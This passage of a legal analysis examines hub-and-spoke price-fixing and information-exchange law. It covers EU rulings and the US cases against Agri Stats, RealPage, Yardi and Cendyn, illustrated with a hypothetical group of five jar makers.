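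Yet both conditions can hold without any agreement. C might announce the increase, wait a week to see whether its rivals follow, and withdraw it if they do not. Each firm knows what the others are doing, and the increase is profitable only if they match it. Livingston repeated the settled rule that this is lawful even when it harms customers, because it is "mere interdependence unaided by an advance understanding". In each successful case, the hub supplied that understanding. O'Donnell's letter, the messages that Toys "R" Us relayed and Cue's running count of signatures gave the spokes some assurance about their rivals before the spokes had to commit.

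The test needs care when the hub is an aggregator, because every data pool meets it in one sense. A survey with a single contributor is worthless, so no firm would pay to join unless it knew that others were joining. This shows an agreement to exchange data, but a plaintiff who wants the per se rule has to show that the firms relied on one another to hold or raise their prices. If a report on average fuel costs helps A mend its furnace, buying it makes sense whatever the others charge for jars, whereas the sense in following a recommendation to charge $220 depends on what the others charge.

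### Three routes to the same aggregator

A plaintiff can sue an aggregator and its contributors over an agreement on price, the exchange of data, or the separate contracts between the aggregator and its clients. One set of facts can support all three claims.

Suppose the jar makers' aggregator sends them a monthly report that names each firm and lists its latest prices, and sells the report to nobody else. Its analyst visits each firm, says the market would bear $220, and mentions that the other four have heard the same advice and seem willing. Under its contract, each firm needs the aggregator's consent to charge less than the analyst recommends. By spring all five firms charge $220, though they have never met.

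The hub-and-spoke claim is that the five jar makers fixed their price through the analyst. His remark about the other four gave each firm the knowledge and assurance it needed, and the arithmetic shows none would have changed its price alone. If a court accepts this, the agreement is per se illegal for the jar makers and, in Livingston's view, for the aggregator too.

In a stand-alone information-exchange claim, the plaintiff need not show that anyone agreed on $220, because the firms plainly agreed to swap data. The court would then apply the rule of reason, and the report would be hard to defend because it lists current prices by firm name. Judges have applied the same reasoning to meat producers' reports, and plaintiffs have also brought hub-and-spoke claims over rent-setting software.

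If there is no rim, a plaintiff can still challenge the separate contracts. The clause in A's contract is an agreement between A and the aggregator about A's prices, whether or not B has one like it. In *Interstate Circuit* the Supreme Court ruled that the cinema company's contracts were illegal even apart from any agreement among the distributors. In the toy case the FTC (1999) argued to the appeals court that the boycott and the individual agreements were each unlawful. But courts judge such contracts under the rule of reason, and A makes only a fifth of the jars. If A alone had signed, its customers could have gone elsewhere, so its contract might do little harm by itself. The computer makers escaped liability for much the same reason. According to INBLF, a network of small law firms, a federal court in California has since been willing to add up the effects of many separate contracts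 with one distributor. If other courts do the same, the absence of a rim would give much less protection to an aggregator with contracts across a whole industry.

Now suppose the aggregator instead publishes one industry-wide average on a public website, a year late and with no names. The information-exchange claim nearly disappears, because none of the five sellers can use the figure to see who has cut a price or to guess what a rival will charge next month, and the food producers can read it as easily as the sellers can. The claim might survive if jar prices hardly changed from year to year, since an old figure would then be a good guide to current prices, but the average would still hide the individual firms.

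The other two claims do not depend on the report, so they survive the change. The analyst still told each firm that the others were willing, and the contracts still restrict what each firm may charge. The new report would help the defendants on these claims only by removing a means of checking on one another, which a court might have treated as evidence of an agreement. To end the claims, the aggregator would also have to keep its analyst out of the firms' pricing and delete the contract clause that restricts it. The five firms would then be buying a public statistic, and charging similar prices would not by itself be illegal.

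### Europe: what a consultant and a travel agent had to know

European Union law applies similar tests but covers somewhat more conduct. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty forbids anticompetitive agreements between firms and "concerted practices", meaning coordination that falls short of an agreement. Two decisions of the EU Court of Justice deal directly with intermediaries.

AC-Treuhand was a Swiss consultancy that served makers of heat stabilisers, which are additives for plastics. The producers ran cartels that fixed prices and divided up customers. AC-Treuhand organised and attended their meetings, collected and shared sales data, and offered to mediate disputes between members. The European Commission fined it a total of €348,000. AC-Treuhand argued that it could not have restricted competition in stabilisers because it neither made nor sold them. Advocate General Nils Wahl, who advised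 the Court of Justice on the case, recommended annulling the fines.

In October 2015 the Court upheld the fines on the consultancy AC-Treuhand. It found nothing in Article 101 that limits the ban to firms active in the cartel's market. The Commission had to show that the consultancy meant to contribute to the producers' common aims, and that it knew of their conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it and accepted the risk. AC-Treuhand had attended the cartel's meetings, so its knowledge was hardly in doubt, and the Court concluded that the whole purpose of its services was to help the cartel succeed. A firm that compiles statistics without knowing that its clients use them to run a cartel would be in a different position. But it could not protect itself simply by avoiding finding out, because the test also covers risks it could reasonably have foreseen and accepted.

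The *Eturas* judgment of January 2016 concerned what the spokes, in this case travel agencies, knew. Eturas ran a Lithuanian online booking system that more than thirty agencies used. In August 2009 its director emailed some of them to ask whether they should reduce their online discounts. Two days later a notice inside the system announced a 3 percent cap on discounts, which would help to "normalise the conditions of competition". The software then cut larger discounts automatically, and an agency could offer more only by taking extra technical steps. Lithuania's competition authority fined Eturas and thirty agencies, although many of the agencies said they had never read the notice.

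The Court of Justice held that sending a message does not prove that anyone read it. The authority needed other objective and consistent evidence that an agency knew what the message said, and the agency had to have a chance to show that it did not know. But if an agency knew and kept using the system without objecting, a court could presume that it had joined the concerted practice, even if the agencies had not replied, voted or spoken to one another.

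An American court would probably want more than this. The film distributors had written O'Donnell's terms into their own contracts, while a Lithuanian travel agency could be implicated just by leaving its software running. The Court of Justice did make it fairly easy to get out. An agency could report the notice to the authorities, show that it had consistently given discounts above the cap, or send a clear objection to the system's administrator without having to find and write to all the other agencies.

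## The Agri Stats cases, 2016 to 2026

Agri Stats, a company in Fort Wayne, Indiana, is a real counterpart to the jar makers' aggregator, with its detailed reports and visiting analyst. It began selling benchmarking reports to chicken producers in 1985, to turkey producers in 2001 and to pork producers in 2007. From 2016, meat buyers, poultry workers, the Justice Department and six states sued it under the antitrust laws. Judges in Chicago and Minnesota disagreed about whether its exchange of data could be illegal in itself, and Agri Stats settled all five cases without a trial.

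### What subscribers sent and what came back

The U.S. Department of Justice's complaint in *United States of America v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2023) is the fullest public account of the company's business. It gives only the government's side, and Agri Stats denied doing anything illegal.

Agri Stats copied data directly from its subscribers' ledgers and internal reports instead of asking them to fill in forms. When a meat processor signed up, a specialist spent two or three weeks matching its accounts to Agri Stats's categories. After that, the processor could send large amounts of data with little effort. For chicken, the data covered the customer, price, product and quantity in every sale, as well as wages, feed costs, bird death rates and the number of breeding chicks on the farms.

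Agri Stats audited the figures and converted them to common measures. It sorted chicken breasts by whether they were whole, sliced, diced or trimmed, then by whether they were frozen or packed in ice, then by packaging, so a processor could compare its prices with its rivals' for nearly the same product.

Agri Stats sent the results back to the processors in "books" of several hundred pages. Weekly chicken sales reports usually came out on a Thursday and covered the week before, while the data in monthly reports was 30 to 60 days old. The Department reproduced one line from a weekly report, about marinated drumsticks in large trays. From it, the processor could work out that it had made about 19 percent of national sales of the product that week, and could see that its price was the second lowest of eight sellers. The line also gave the average price, the price charged by the top quarter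 of sellers, and the revenue the processor had lost by charging less than either.

Agri Stats staff visited subscribers several times a year to discuss price "opportunities", and the same employee often advised several competitors. When one processor considered cancelling its bacon report, staff pointed out that it could earn another $100,000 by raising prices on particular bacon products. An executive at the pork processor Smithfield summed up the staff's advice as "Just raise your price."

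To receive the reports, a processor had to contribute complete data for all its plants. Agri Stats told processors which of their competitors were taking part. To persuade Tyson to include all its pork plants, Agri Stats promised to bring in JBS and Hormel fully, and both joined within the year. This is evidence of an agreement to share data, but not necessarily of an agreement on prices.

Agri Stats refused to sell its reports to meat buyers. When a restaurant group asked for them, an employee replied that providing them "would not be prudent" and asked the group to imagine Tyson negotiating with a customer who could quote Tyson's profits. Drug makers, poultry breeders and trade associations could get much more limited versions. According to the Department, Agri Stats's subscribers sold at least 90 percent of American chicken, at least 80 percent of pork and about 90 percent of turkey.

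An outside company managed the exchange, as the agencies had recommended to hospitals in Statement 6. But much of the data was a week old rather than three months, and Agri Stats would report a product's average even when the recipient was one of only two sellers. Suppose the recipient sold 40,000 pounds at $1.00, and the report shows total sales of 100,000 pounds at an average of $1.12. The recipient can subtract its own $40,000 from the $112,000 total to find that its rival sold 60,000 pounds for $72,000, or $1.20 a pound.

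### Putting names to the numbers

Agri Stats removed companies' names from the figures, so that a plant might appear only as a line number. But it also listed the participating companies and plants at the front of its reports, and the Department alleged that processors regularly worked out which figures belonged to which company or plant.

Subscribers could start by identifying a plant that had done something unusual, which anyone in the industry would recognise. Tyson's director of competitive intelligence testified that once he had identified a plant on one page, he could find it in the other books because Agri Stats often gave figures to four decimal places. Two plants seldom share a figure that precise, so it identifies a plant almost as well as its name does.

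Tyson held regular meetings, which it called the "naming process", to discuss competitors' pork prices. An employee at Mountaire, a chicken producer, considered it part of her official duties to identify competitors. A Cargill spreadsheet from December 2015 tracked the turkey prices of Butterball, Jennie-O, Cooper Farms and Perdue. The Department said that processors had told Agri Stats staff about these practices over the years and that Agri Stats did nothing to stop them. At least one subscriber had threatened to drop certain reports if Agri Stats stopped listing the participants.

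Processors could sometimes learn about competitors' prices by asking Agri Stats. In 2016 some of Cargill's customers complained that its ground turkey cost more than its competitors', and a Cargill employee asked her account manager at Agri Stats about it. The account manager replied with price gaps for each supermarket chain. She wrote that Cargill was 24 cents higher than the "other supplier" for one product at the Texas chain H-E-B. There was apparently only one other supplier, so Cargill could work out what its rival charged H-E-B. According to the Department, Agri Stats had no antitrust compliance programme and gave its staff no antitrust training.

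### Chasing the average

The Department's main allegation about prices was that processors used the reports to find products they were selling too cheaply. In January 2010 Tyson's fresh chicken for supermarkets sold for 3.8 cents a pound less than the national average. Tyson gave its sales staff the weekly Agri Stats figures to use in negotiations and tracked the gap every week. The gap was hard to close because competitors were raising their prices too, and one executive wrote that Tyson had to "out run" their increases. By May 2012 Tyson had raised the average price of these products by more than 20 percent.

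Sanderson Farms kept a list of customers ranked by how far their prices fell below the Agri Stats figure. In December 2012, an executive reported more than $18 million in price increases over six months. Cargill's turkey prices rose from three cents below the national average in late 2013 to well above it.

The five jar makers show how this could push up prices across an industry. Their average price is $210. If A and B raise their prices to $210, the average becomes $212.40, and C is now below average even though its price hasn't changed. If A, B and C then all move to $212.40, the average rises to $213.84, and all three are below average again. If the firms below average keep raising their prices to match it, all five end up charging close to $218, which is E's price. If D and E had instead cut their prices to $210 when A and B raised theirs, the average would have stayed at $210.

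Executives at Smithfield and Tyson testified that they knew of no instance of processors using the reports to cut prices. This is useful evidence, but a 20 percent price rise at Tyson does not show how much the reports contributed, because feed costs and demand also affect the price of chicken. A firm may legally raise its prices on its own, so the Department's case depended on the agreement to share the data.

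Processors also allegedly used the data to avoid producing too much. Hens start laying about six months after a producer places them as chicks, so rivals can use the number of breeding chicks to estimate later chicken supply. Agri Stats's manual listed forecasting as the figure's purpose. In a 2009 call with investors, Joe Sanderson, then chief executive of Sanderson Farms, said that expanding made no sense because Agri Stats data showed that nobody else was going to. In September 2014 an Agri Stats vice president sent several chicken companies a presentation praising them for their "control" over production.

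### The chicken ruling of 2023

Chicken buyers sued in Chicago in 2016, pork buyers in Minnesota in 2018 and turkey buyers in Chicago in 2019. They accused the producers of agreeing to limit supply and raise prices, which is illegal per se, and described the Agri Stats reports as a means of doing so. Some of them also brought a stand-alone information-exchange claim under the rule of reason. The judges' main rulings on the buyers' suits and the government's were:

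| Case, court and date | Claim that producers agreed on prices or supply | Claim that the exchange itself was illegal |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken buyers, Chicago, June 2023 | Survived against eleven producers; failed against Agri Stats | Failed against Agri Stats |
| Government, Minnesota, May 2024 | Not in the case | Survived a motion to dismiss |
| Pork buyers, Minnesota, March 2025 | Mostly survived | Survived |
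| Government, Minnesota, February 2026 | Not in the case | Survived; went forward to trial |
| Turkey buyers, Chicago, July 2026 | Survived against at least three producers | Failed |

In the chicken case, the defendants filed 38 motions for summary judgment, which ask a judge to decide a claim without a trial because the evidence could support only one outcome. Judge Thomas Durkin ruled on them on June 30, 2023. According to the trade publication Feed Strategy, he found that a jury could conclude eleven producers, including Tyson, Pilgrim's Pride and Sanderson Farms, had conspired, and he cleared six others.

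Durkin also dismissed the claims against Agri Stats. He did not think that having "provided a convenient form to transmit the information" was enough to make it part of a conspiracy. *Chicken Price-Fixing Case Pared Down as Trial Approaches*, a 2023 article on the ruling, reports that he found Agri Stats's messages to producers did not go beyond generic advice, and that it would be unreasonable to infer from them that the company had helped producers communicate about cutting supply. He evidently thought the producers might have formed a rim, but saw no evidence that Agri Stats had helped.

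Monts, Bernick and colleagues, the lawyers who had just won the case for Agri Stats, called the decision a significant sign that courts might be sceptical of such theories (*Hogan Lovells defeats Broiler Chicken price fixing and information exchange claims*). The Justice Department was not deterred by the decision.

Sanderson Farms later won a jury trial, according to Jurimatic's case summary, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*. Agri Stats was no longer a defendant by then, so the jury did not decide whether its services were lawful.

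### The government's case

On September 28, 2023, three months after Durkin's ruling, the Justice Department sued Agri Stats in Minnesota. It named the processors as co-conspirators but did not sue them. The suit's three counts, one each for chicken, pork and turkey, were stand-alone information-exchange claims. The Department therefore did not have to prove that Agri Stats had joined an agreement on prices or supply, which the chicken buyers had been unable to show. It sought an order to stop the conduct, not damages. Minnesota, California, North Carolina, Tennessee, Texas and Utah joined the suit that November.

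In *United States of America v. Agri Stats, Inc* (May 28, 2024), Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused Agri Stats's request to move the case to Illinois or Indiana, or else to dismiss it. Agri Stats had stopped its turkey reports and most of its American pork reports in 2019, and argued that there was nothing left to forbid. Tunheim decided that the plaintiffs had alleged "just enough" risk that the reports would return. The plaintiffs alleged that executives had said they wanted to resume the reports once the private suits ended, and that the company still insisted the reports were lawful.

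Agri Stats argued that Durkin had already settled the question for chicken. Tunheim replied that one trial court's decision does not bind another, and that Durkin's ruling depended on the evidence he had seen. Tunheim left open whether the exchange had harmed competition.

In March 2025 the judge in the pork buyers' case found real factual disputes over whether producers had agreed to fix prices, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Agri Stats, Pork Producers Blocked From Ending Price-Fixing Case* (2025). He also allowed the stand-alone exchange claim to go to trial. A later brief by the Justice Department and the states, *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Agri Stats' Motion for Summary Judgment* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2025), quotes his reasoning. He held that exchanging averages that do not identify any firm can still be illegal, and that legality depends on whether the information "tends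 to suppress competition, not on the format". In assessing the risk he considered how sensitive, detailed and recent the data was, and whether the public could get it.

Agri Stats then asked Tunheim for summary judgment on the government's chicken claims. It argued that the plaintiffs could win only with a statistical study showing that prices had risen, or output had fallen, across the whole market. It also wanted the judge to consider its six standard books separately, because it thought the plaintiffs' evidence concerned only the sales reports. The plaintiffs replied that a court may also infer harm from indirect evidence, such as the firms' market power and the kind of data they shared, and that Agri Stats did much more than publish six books.

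Their main statistical evidence came from Marc Rysman, an economist at Boston University. For each chicken producer, he compared the ten products that Agri Stats had told it were priced too low with the ten at the other end of the list. The first ten were about twice as likely to rise in price the next month as the other ten were to fall. This fits the pattern in the jar example, but when all prices are rising, some difference would appear even without the reports, unless the analysis allowed for the trend. Agri Stats objected that the comparison did not show whether overall chicken prices were any higher.

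Rysman could test the other meats more directly, because Agri Stats had stopped reporting on them. He estimated that pork, turkey and bacon prices all fell after the reports ended, and that bacon prices had risen when the bacon report began. The parties redacted the size of these changes in the public version. The plaintiffs argued that the results also applied to chicken, since Agri Stats had called the three programmes "substantively identical". However, the processors were also being sued when the turkey and pork reports stopped, which may have made them more careful about prices.

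On February 24, 2026, Tunheim denied Agri Stats's motion for summary judgment in the Justice Department's suit, finding "numerous issues of material fact" about whether its contracts with customers had substantially harmed competition (MLex, *Agri Stats' motion for summary judgment in US DOJ information-sharing suit denied*, 2026). He would not rule out particular reports in advance, and he allowed both sides' experts to testify. The same day, he set a trial without a jury for May 4, before the pork buyers' jury trial. He rejected Agri Stats's argument that holding the trials in this order would violate its right to a jury in the pork case (MLex, *Trial in DOJ antitrust lawsuit against Agri Stats set for May 4*, 2026).

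### The settlements of 2026

By then Agri Stats was also settling with private plaintiffs. Poultry plant workers had sued in Maryland in 2019, claiming that their employers had conspired since 2000 to hold down wages. They said that executives discussed pay at unrecorded meetings, that plant managers swapped wage plans, and that the companies exchanged pay data through firms such as Agri Stats. They alleged the same kind of harm as in *Todd v. Exxon*, where oil companies shared salary data.

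According to the workers' lawyers, Cohen Milstein (2026), the court approved $398.05 million in settlements in June 2025 and the settlement with Agri Stats on March 10, 2026. Agri Stats agreed to remove plant-level labour costs from its chicken reports. The settlement total does not measure the harm done by Agri Stats's surveys, because the workers had also accused their employers of agreeing in person on pay.

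At the end of March 2026, Agri Stats agreed to change its practices in settlements with the turkey and chicken plaintiffs (Neeley, *DOJ Settles Agri Stats Antitrust Case*, 2026). Durkin had already dismissed the claims against it in the chicken case. In a settlement with pork consumers, Agri Stats agreed to drop its sales reports and some plant-level data if it ever resumed pork reporting. Agri007's *Agri Stats agrees to limit its data sharing* (2026), a post on a farming blog, puts the pork consumers' total settlements at $212.2 million, while Neeley gives $180 million for the pork litigation. The two may have counted different settlements.

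On April 24 Tunheim postponed the government trial because the two sides said they were close to a deal. Under the settlement they announced on May 7, Agri Stats would stop selling sales reports, accept other limits on its data, and let meat buyers purchase its remaining reports. Clough (2026) reported on September 11 that the court had given final approval. The settlement includes no admission by Agri Stats, and the judge made no findings on whether it had broken the law.

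On July 7, between the announcement and the approval, Judge Sunil Harjani in Chicago granted the producers summary judgment on the turkey buyers' rule-of-reason claims over the information exchange, according to A&O Shearman's *Federal Judge Rules On Summary Judgment* (2026). He sent the per se claims to two jury trials, the first against Butterball, Jennie-O and Prestage. The buyers can still try to prove that the producers agreed to cut production, and can use the Agri Stats reports as evidence.

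### Agri Stats's defence

When the government sued in 2023, Agri Stats's lawyer Justin Bernick said its benchmarking helped keep production costs and consumer prices low, according to The Pig Site's *US DOJ files meat industry antitrust case against Agri Stats* (2023). After the settlement, he said the company was confident it would have won but had settled to continue its business without the burden of litigation. Its president, Eric Scholer, said chicken had become much cheaper since 1985, the amount available had grown several-fold, and Agri Stats had been "instrumental" in making the industry more efficient. Farm Policy News' *DOJ Reaches Settlement with Agri Stats Over Meat Price-Fixing* (2026) quotes Scholer on how hard it was for a small company to fight a government agency with unlimited resources.

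Producers could use the data to cut costs, as jar maker A could with its fuel figures, so the Department went too far when it said in its complaint that Agri Stats had no legitimate justification. But the cost-cutting justification is strongest for the reports on farms and processing plants, because ranking companies by their drumstick prices does not help any of them raise chickens more cheaply.

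The long fall in chicken prices is weaker evidence, because better breeding and cheaper feed could also lower prices. The Department claimed that buyers paid more than they would have without the exchange, which could be true even while prices fell.

Agri Stats also argued that its data was aggregated, anonymous and historical. Its sales reports did cover only completed sales, which had counted in the flooring makers' favour in 1925. But last week's price is a good guide to this week's, and the count of breeding chicks was useful mainly because it helped producers predict future supply. The processors' own documents and testimony are also strong evidence that many of them could identify their competitors in the data.

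### What the trial would have tested

A trial would have shown whether Agri Stats could document the savings it claimed. The 2025 and 2026 motions on chicken dealt only with harm to competition, which plaintiffs have to show first. The government said that Agri Stats had produced no evidence of benefits, but Agri Stats did not yet have to prove any. Even if it had proved them, the plaintiffs could still have won by showing that reports without prices would bring much the same savings.

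Tunheim would also have had to decide which data harmed competition. Law360 reported that Agri Stats had complained in January 2025 that the Department would not identify the fields it considered unlawful. The Department objected to the exchange as a whole, including the visits and phone calls. Tunheim might have ruled separately on sales, supply and cost figures, and other aggregators would have learned whether cost data alone could make them liable. They now have to infer the answer from what Agri Stats agreed to stop doing, which may include legal practices it gave up to avoid a trial.

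Some of the most damaging evidence also needed cross-examination. According to the government's brief, Joe Sanderson gave conflicting testimony about his remark to investors, and the government's lawyers said only a trial could settle which version to believe. At trial, Agri Stats's experts would have challenged Rysman's estimates of falling prices.

The losing side could then have appealed, and a decision by the federal appeals court would have bound trial judges in Minnesota and six other states. As it is, a Chicago court dismissed the exchange claim against Agri Stats, a Minnesota court was about to hold a trial on it, and neither court has to follow the other. The turkey trials are unlikely to resolve the difference, because the juries will decide whether producers agreed to cut production.

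## RealPage and other pricing software, 2022 to 2026

RealPage, a software company in Richardson, Texas, told landlords what rent to charge, whereas Agri Stats told a chicken producer that its drumsticks sold for less than the average and left the producer to decide how to respond. Renters began suing RealPage in 2022, and the Justice Department sued it in August 2024. Other plaintiffs sued Yardi, which sells similar software to landlords, and Cendyn, which sells it to casino hotels. By the summer of 2026, two federal appeals courts had reached opposite results in cases about Cendyn's software.

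### From a report to a price

Suppose the jar makers' aggregator replaces its monthly report with a program at each firm's order desk. The program receives the firms' invoices and order books throughout the day. When a food producer asks C for a quote, the program shows C's salesman a price. He can press a key to accept it, or fill in a form explaining why he wants to charge something else.

The program never shows C a rival's figures, so in that respect C knows less than before. Its salesman cannot match plants as Tyson's staff could across the Agri Stats books. The rivals' figures still affect what C charges, and they do so faster than they would through a report that a manager has to read and think about.

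The effect on customers depends largely on whose profit the program maximizes. If it maximizes C's profit on the assumption that the other four firms keep their prices unchanged, it will not suggest $220, which would cut C's monthly profit from $400,000 to $250,000. It may well suggest $200, which would raise that profit to $450,000. If it maximizes the five firms' combined profit, it will show $220 on all five screens, and C will make $500,000 a month as long as the others accept too. In either case, the salesman sees a number and a key, and cannot tell which kind of program he is using.

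### How RealPage arrived at a rent

The Justice Department's complaint (Federal Register, 2025) covers three RealPage programs, YieldStar, AIRM and LRO. According to the Department, YieldStar and AIRM used landlords' non-public data at several stages. RealPage trained AIRM's pricing model on this data, so what the model learned about renters came partly from other landlords' buildings. Both programs also used competitors' data to recommend a rent for each floor plan, such as all the two-bedroom apartments in a building, and again to price individual apartments.

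The data for this last step included future occupancy. Leases have end dates, so a company that holds the leases for a whole district can see in March how many apartments are likely to become vacant in June. If it expects very few vacancies, a landlord has less reason to offer a discount now. Chicken producers could use the count of breeding chicks in much the same way. LRO instead relied mainly on each landlord to enter the data about competitors.

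Landlords did not have to follow RealPage's recommendations. The American Antitrust Institute accepts this in *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), although it is an advocacy group that favours strict enforcement and thinks RealPage managed a cartel. It objects that declining a recommendation was slow and difficult, while RealPage encouraged landlords to switch on a feature that accepted recommendations automatically. According to the Justice Department, RealPage's pricing advisers also monitored whether landlords complied. JD Supra's *Justice Department Sues RealPage over AI Pricing Scheme* describes a further allegation that "guardrails" in the software kept prices from falling below certain thresholds.

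The Department also accused RealPage of training landlords to limit concessions, such as a free month's rent. A concession is a price cut that competitors may not notice, because the advertised rent stays the same. A free month on a year's lease at $2,000 a month, for example, lowers the average rent to $1,833.

A landlord might reasonably raise the rent even if it leaves more apartments empty. Suppose a landlord with 100 apartments lets 97 of them at $2,000, which brings in $194,000 a month. If it raises the rent to $2,100 and still lets 93, it takes in $195,300. But if the building across the street stays at $2,000 and the landlord can let only 90, it takes in $189,000. The increase pays only if enough of its neighbours also raise their rents, and those neighbours may well be using the same software. The Justice Department alleged that RealPage had about 80 percent of the market for commercial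 software of this kind, according to Multifamily Executive's *Justice Department Sues RealPage for Alleged Algorithmic Pricing Scheme*. That figure is a share of software sales, and the share of apartments RealPage priced in any one city could be much lower, since many landlords use no such software.

RealPage called the allegations baseless and said its products complied with the law. The natural defence for a company in its position is that landlords could decline the recommended prices, but the strength of that defence depends on how often they did. Aggregators have also traditionally pointed out that they combine their clients' figures and remove the names. Both precautions help keep rivals from seeing one another's data, but they do little to stop one program from using all the landlords' data to price everyone's apartments, because it can do so even if no landlord can identify a competitor.

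No court ruled on the merits of the government's case. In November 2025 RealPage agreed to accept a monitor for three years and limits on its use of non-public data (Godoy, *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting*, 2025). Gail Slater, then head of the Antitrust Division, thought the terms were as good as anything the Department would have won at trial. The law firm Taft, in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, noted that RealPage paid no fine and admitted nothing, and told landlords they could carry on "mostly with business as usual". Some landlords settled separately. The Federal Register published a proposed settlement with Cortland, which the Department had accused of agreeing with RealPage and other landlords to share information and align prices. By July 2026 a judge had entered final judgment in the case against another landlord, LivCor (Mealey's, *Final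 Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute*, 2026).

### The renters' cases

The private suits have produced more law than the government's. These are the main rulings:

| Case, court and date | Result | Fact that mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| RealPage renters, Tennessee, December 2023 | Went forward under the rule of reason | Landlords gave RealPage private data knowing that their rivals did too |
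| *Duffy v. Yardi*, Washington State, December 2024 | Went forward under the per se rule | Landlords accepted an advertised offer to trade data for higher rents |
| *Gibson v. Cendyn*, Ninth Circuit, August 2025 | Dismissed | Hotel guests did not claim that Cendyn pooled data, and dropped the claim that hotels had agreed with one another |
| *Mach v. Yardi*, California state court, October 2025 | Defendants won on the evidence | The software did not use clients' confidential rents to price other clients' apartments |
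| *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars*, Third Circuit, July 2026 | Revived after dismissal | Hotel guests claimed that Cendyn pooled data and that hotels took its advice 90 percent of the time |

In the first of these, Chief Judge Waverly Crenshaw had to decide whether dozens of complaints by renters against RealPage and its clients, which the courts had combined in Nashville, described an agreement among landlords. He wrote that the most persuasive evidence was that each landlord gave RealPage its private data knowing that RealPage would require the same of its competitors. This made sense only if the landlord expected to benefit from its rivals' data in return. The Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to the film distributors in 1939.

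Crenshaw nevertheless chose the rule of reason. The renters had not shown when each landlord joined, that the landlords had expressly agreed with one another, or that they had given RealPage complete control of their prices. He also thought that price fixing by algorithm was too new for a court to condemn it without evidence from economists. He dismissed a parallel suit over student housing because, as Multifamily Dive reported, those plaintiffs had done less to show that the landlords had power over prices.

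A year later, Judge Robert Lasnik in Seattle considered a very similar complaint in *Duffy v. Yardi Systems, Inc.* (2024) and disagreed with Crenshaw about which rule applied. Renters had sued Yardi and ten landlords over Yardi's RENTmaximizer program. According to their complaint, Yardi advertised the program as a way to raise rents above what a competitive market would bear, and clients said publicly that they no longer worried about competitors undercutting them. Lasnik treated the advertising as an invitation that landlords accepted by signing up and sending in their data, much as the distributors had accepted the invitation in the cinema manager's letter.

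He objected that Crenshaw's approach used the same doubts twice. A judge first asks whether the complaint plausibly describes an agreement, and then what kind of agreement it is. If the answer to the first question is yes, weak evidence of the agreement is no reason to treat price fixing as something milder. The novelty of the method did not matter either, because the Supreme Court held in 1940 that the "machinery" competitors use to fix prices is immaterial.

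Lasnik's logic seems sound for the agreement he described, in which landlords agreed to charge what Yardi told them to. Crenshaw's hesitation makes more sense if the landlords clearly agreed only to share data, because courts apply the rule of reason to stand-alone information exchanges. The judges therefore disagree largely about how far a landlord commits itself when it buys the software.

The landlords in Seattle had argued that Yardi only automated what anyone could do with a calculator and public listings. Lasnik could not accept this at that early stage because he had to assume the complaint's allegations were true, including that the software used private data. He added that the defendants might later show they had supplied no sensitive data, or had ignored Yardi's recommendations often enough to make an agreement unlikely.

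Yardi won a similar case in another court by showing what its program did with the data. In *Mach v. Yardi*, California renters sued under state law over the same product, by then renamed Revenue IQ. Yardi handed over its source code early in the case, and on October 6, 2025, Judge Michael Markman ruled for Yardi and the landlords without a trial. Yardi (2025) announced that the program "does not, and by design cannot" use a client's confidential prices to recommend rents. Yardi is an interested party, but Inside Class Actions' *California Court Rejects First Algorithmic Price-Fixing Case to Reach Summary Judgment* (2025) also reports that the court relied on evidence Yardi produced, which it called "critical". In *'Forthright' Yardi Source Code Production Beats Rent Suit* (Koenig, 2025), Yardi's lawyers say that no earlier ruling had ended such claims by examining the code itself.

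Lasnik had thus applied the harshest rule in antitrust law to Yardi's software, and Markman cleared it ten months later. The rulings did not really conflict, because Lasnik ruled on the renters' allegations about the program and Markman ruled on the evidence. A defendant whose software keeps its clients' data apart has good reason to prove it as early as possible, since going to trial is expensive even if the defendant wins.

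### Two casino towns, one program

Cendyn's main pricing product, GuestRev, continuously collects a hotel's room prices and occupancy and recommends a rate at least once a day. A hotel can let the program upload its prices automatically, and employees need special permission to override them. Guests sued hotels in Las Vegas and Atlantic City that used it.

The Las Vegas case reached the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, as *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*. The guests had originally claimed both that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use the software and follow its advice, and that the separate licences between Cendyn and each hotel had together raised prices. They abandoned the first claim during the appeal, and the court upheld the dismissal of the second in August 2025.

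Judge Bea, who wrote the opinion, noted that the guests did not claim that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. He compared the software to a market research firm that tells several hotels that guests like to sleep late after a night in the casino. The hotels might all start charging for late check-out, but each would still want to take customers from the others. The licences also left the hotels free to set their own prices and to use other software. In his view, the licences were closer to ordinary sales contracts than to restraints on competition, so a court had no reason to weigh their benefits and harms.

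This makes the third route to liability, through the aggregator's separate contracts, harder for plaintiffs in the western states. A plaintiff there has to show that the contract itself affects how clients compete. A clause like the jar makers', which required their aggregator to approve any discount, might still do that because it limits the prices a client can charge. According to the Law360 case summary, the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case in December 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to take it the following April.

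The Atlantic City guests claimed that the hotels had agreed with one another. A federal judge in New Jersey dismissed the claim because the complaint did not allege that the hotels' data "are pooled or otherwise commingled into a common dataset" (quoted in Holland & Knight, 2026). The Third Circuit revived it on July 29, 2026, in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026). The court found that the complaint did allege pooling, because the guests had written that the algorithm analysed each hotel's non-public data "along with" the same kind of data from its competitors. Judge McKee thought that asking for more detail would mean expecting the guests to explain secret software before they had a chance to examine it.

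McKee also relied on the allegation that the hotels accepted 90 percent of the recommendations. Cendyn allegedly told them to override the program only in cases of "need and extreme circumstances", and scored each hotel on how often it departed from the program's advice. A former Cendyn executive had encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom" when competition became fierce. The trial judge had counted it against the guests that the hotels started using the software at different times over fourteen years. McKee considered this largely irrelevant, because the guests were complaining about how the hotels had used the software since 2018, and software that learns from data could have become a means of coordination long after some hotels bought it.

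The International Center for Law & Economics had asked the court whether gas stations that use the same spreadsheet formula are breaking the law. McKee replied that spreadsheet users do not send it their secrets or rely on it for assurance that nobody will undercut them. He preferred a comparison by Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission, who said that if "a guy named Bob" may not collect rivals' confidential price strategies and tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably may not do so either.

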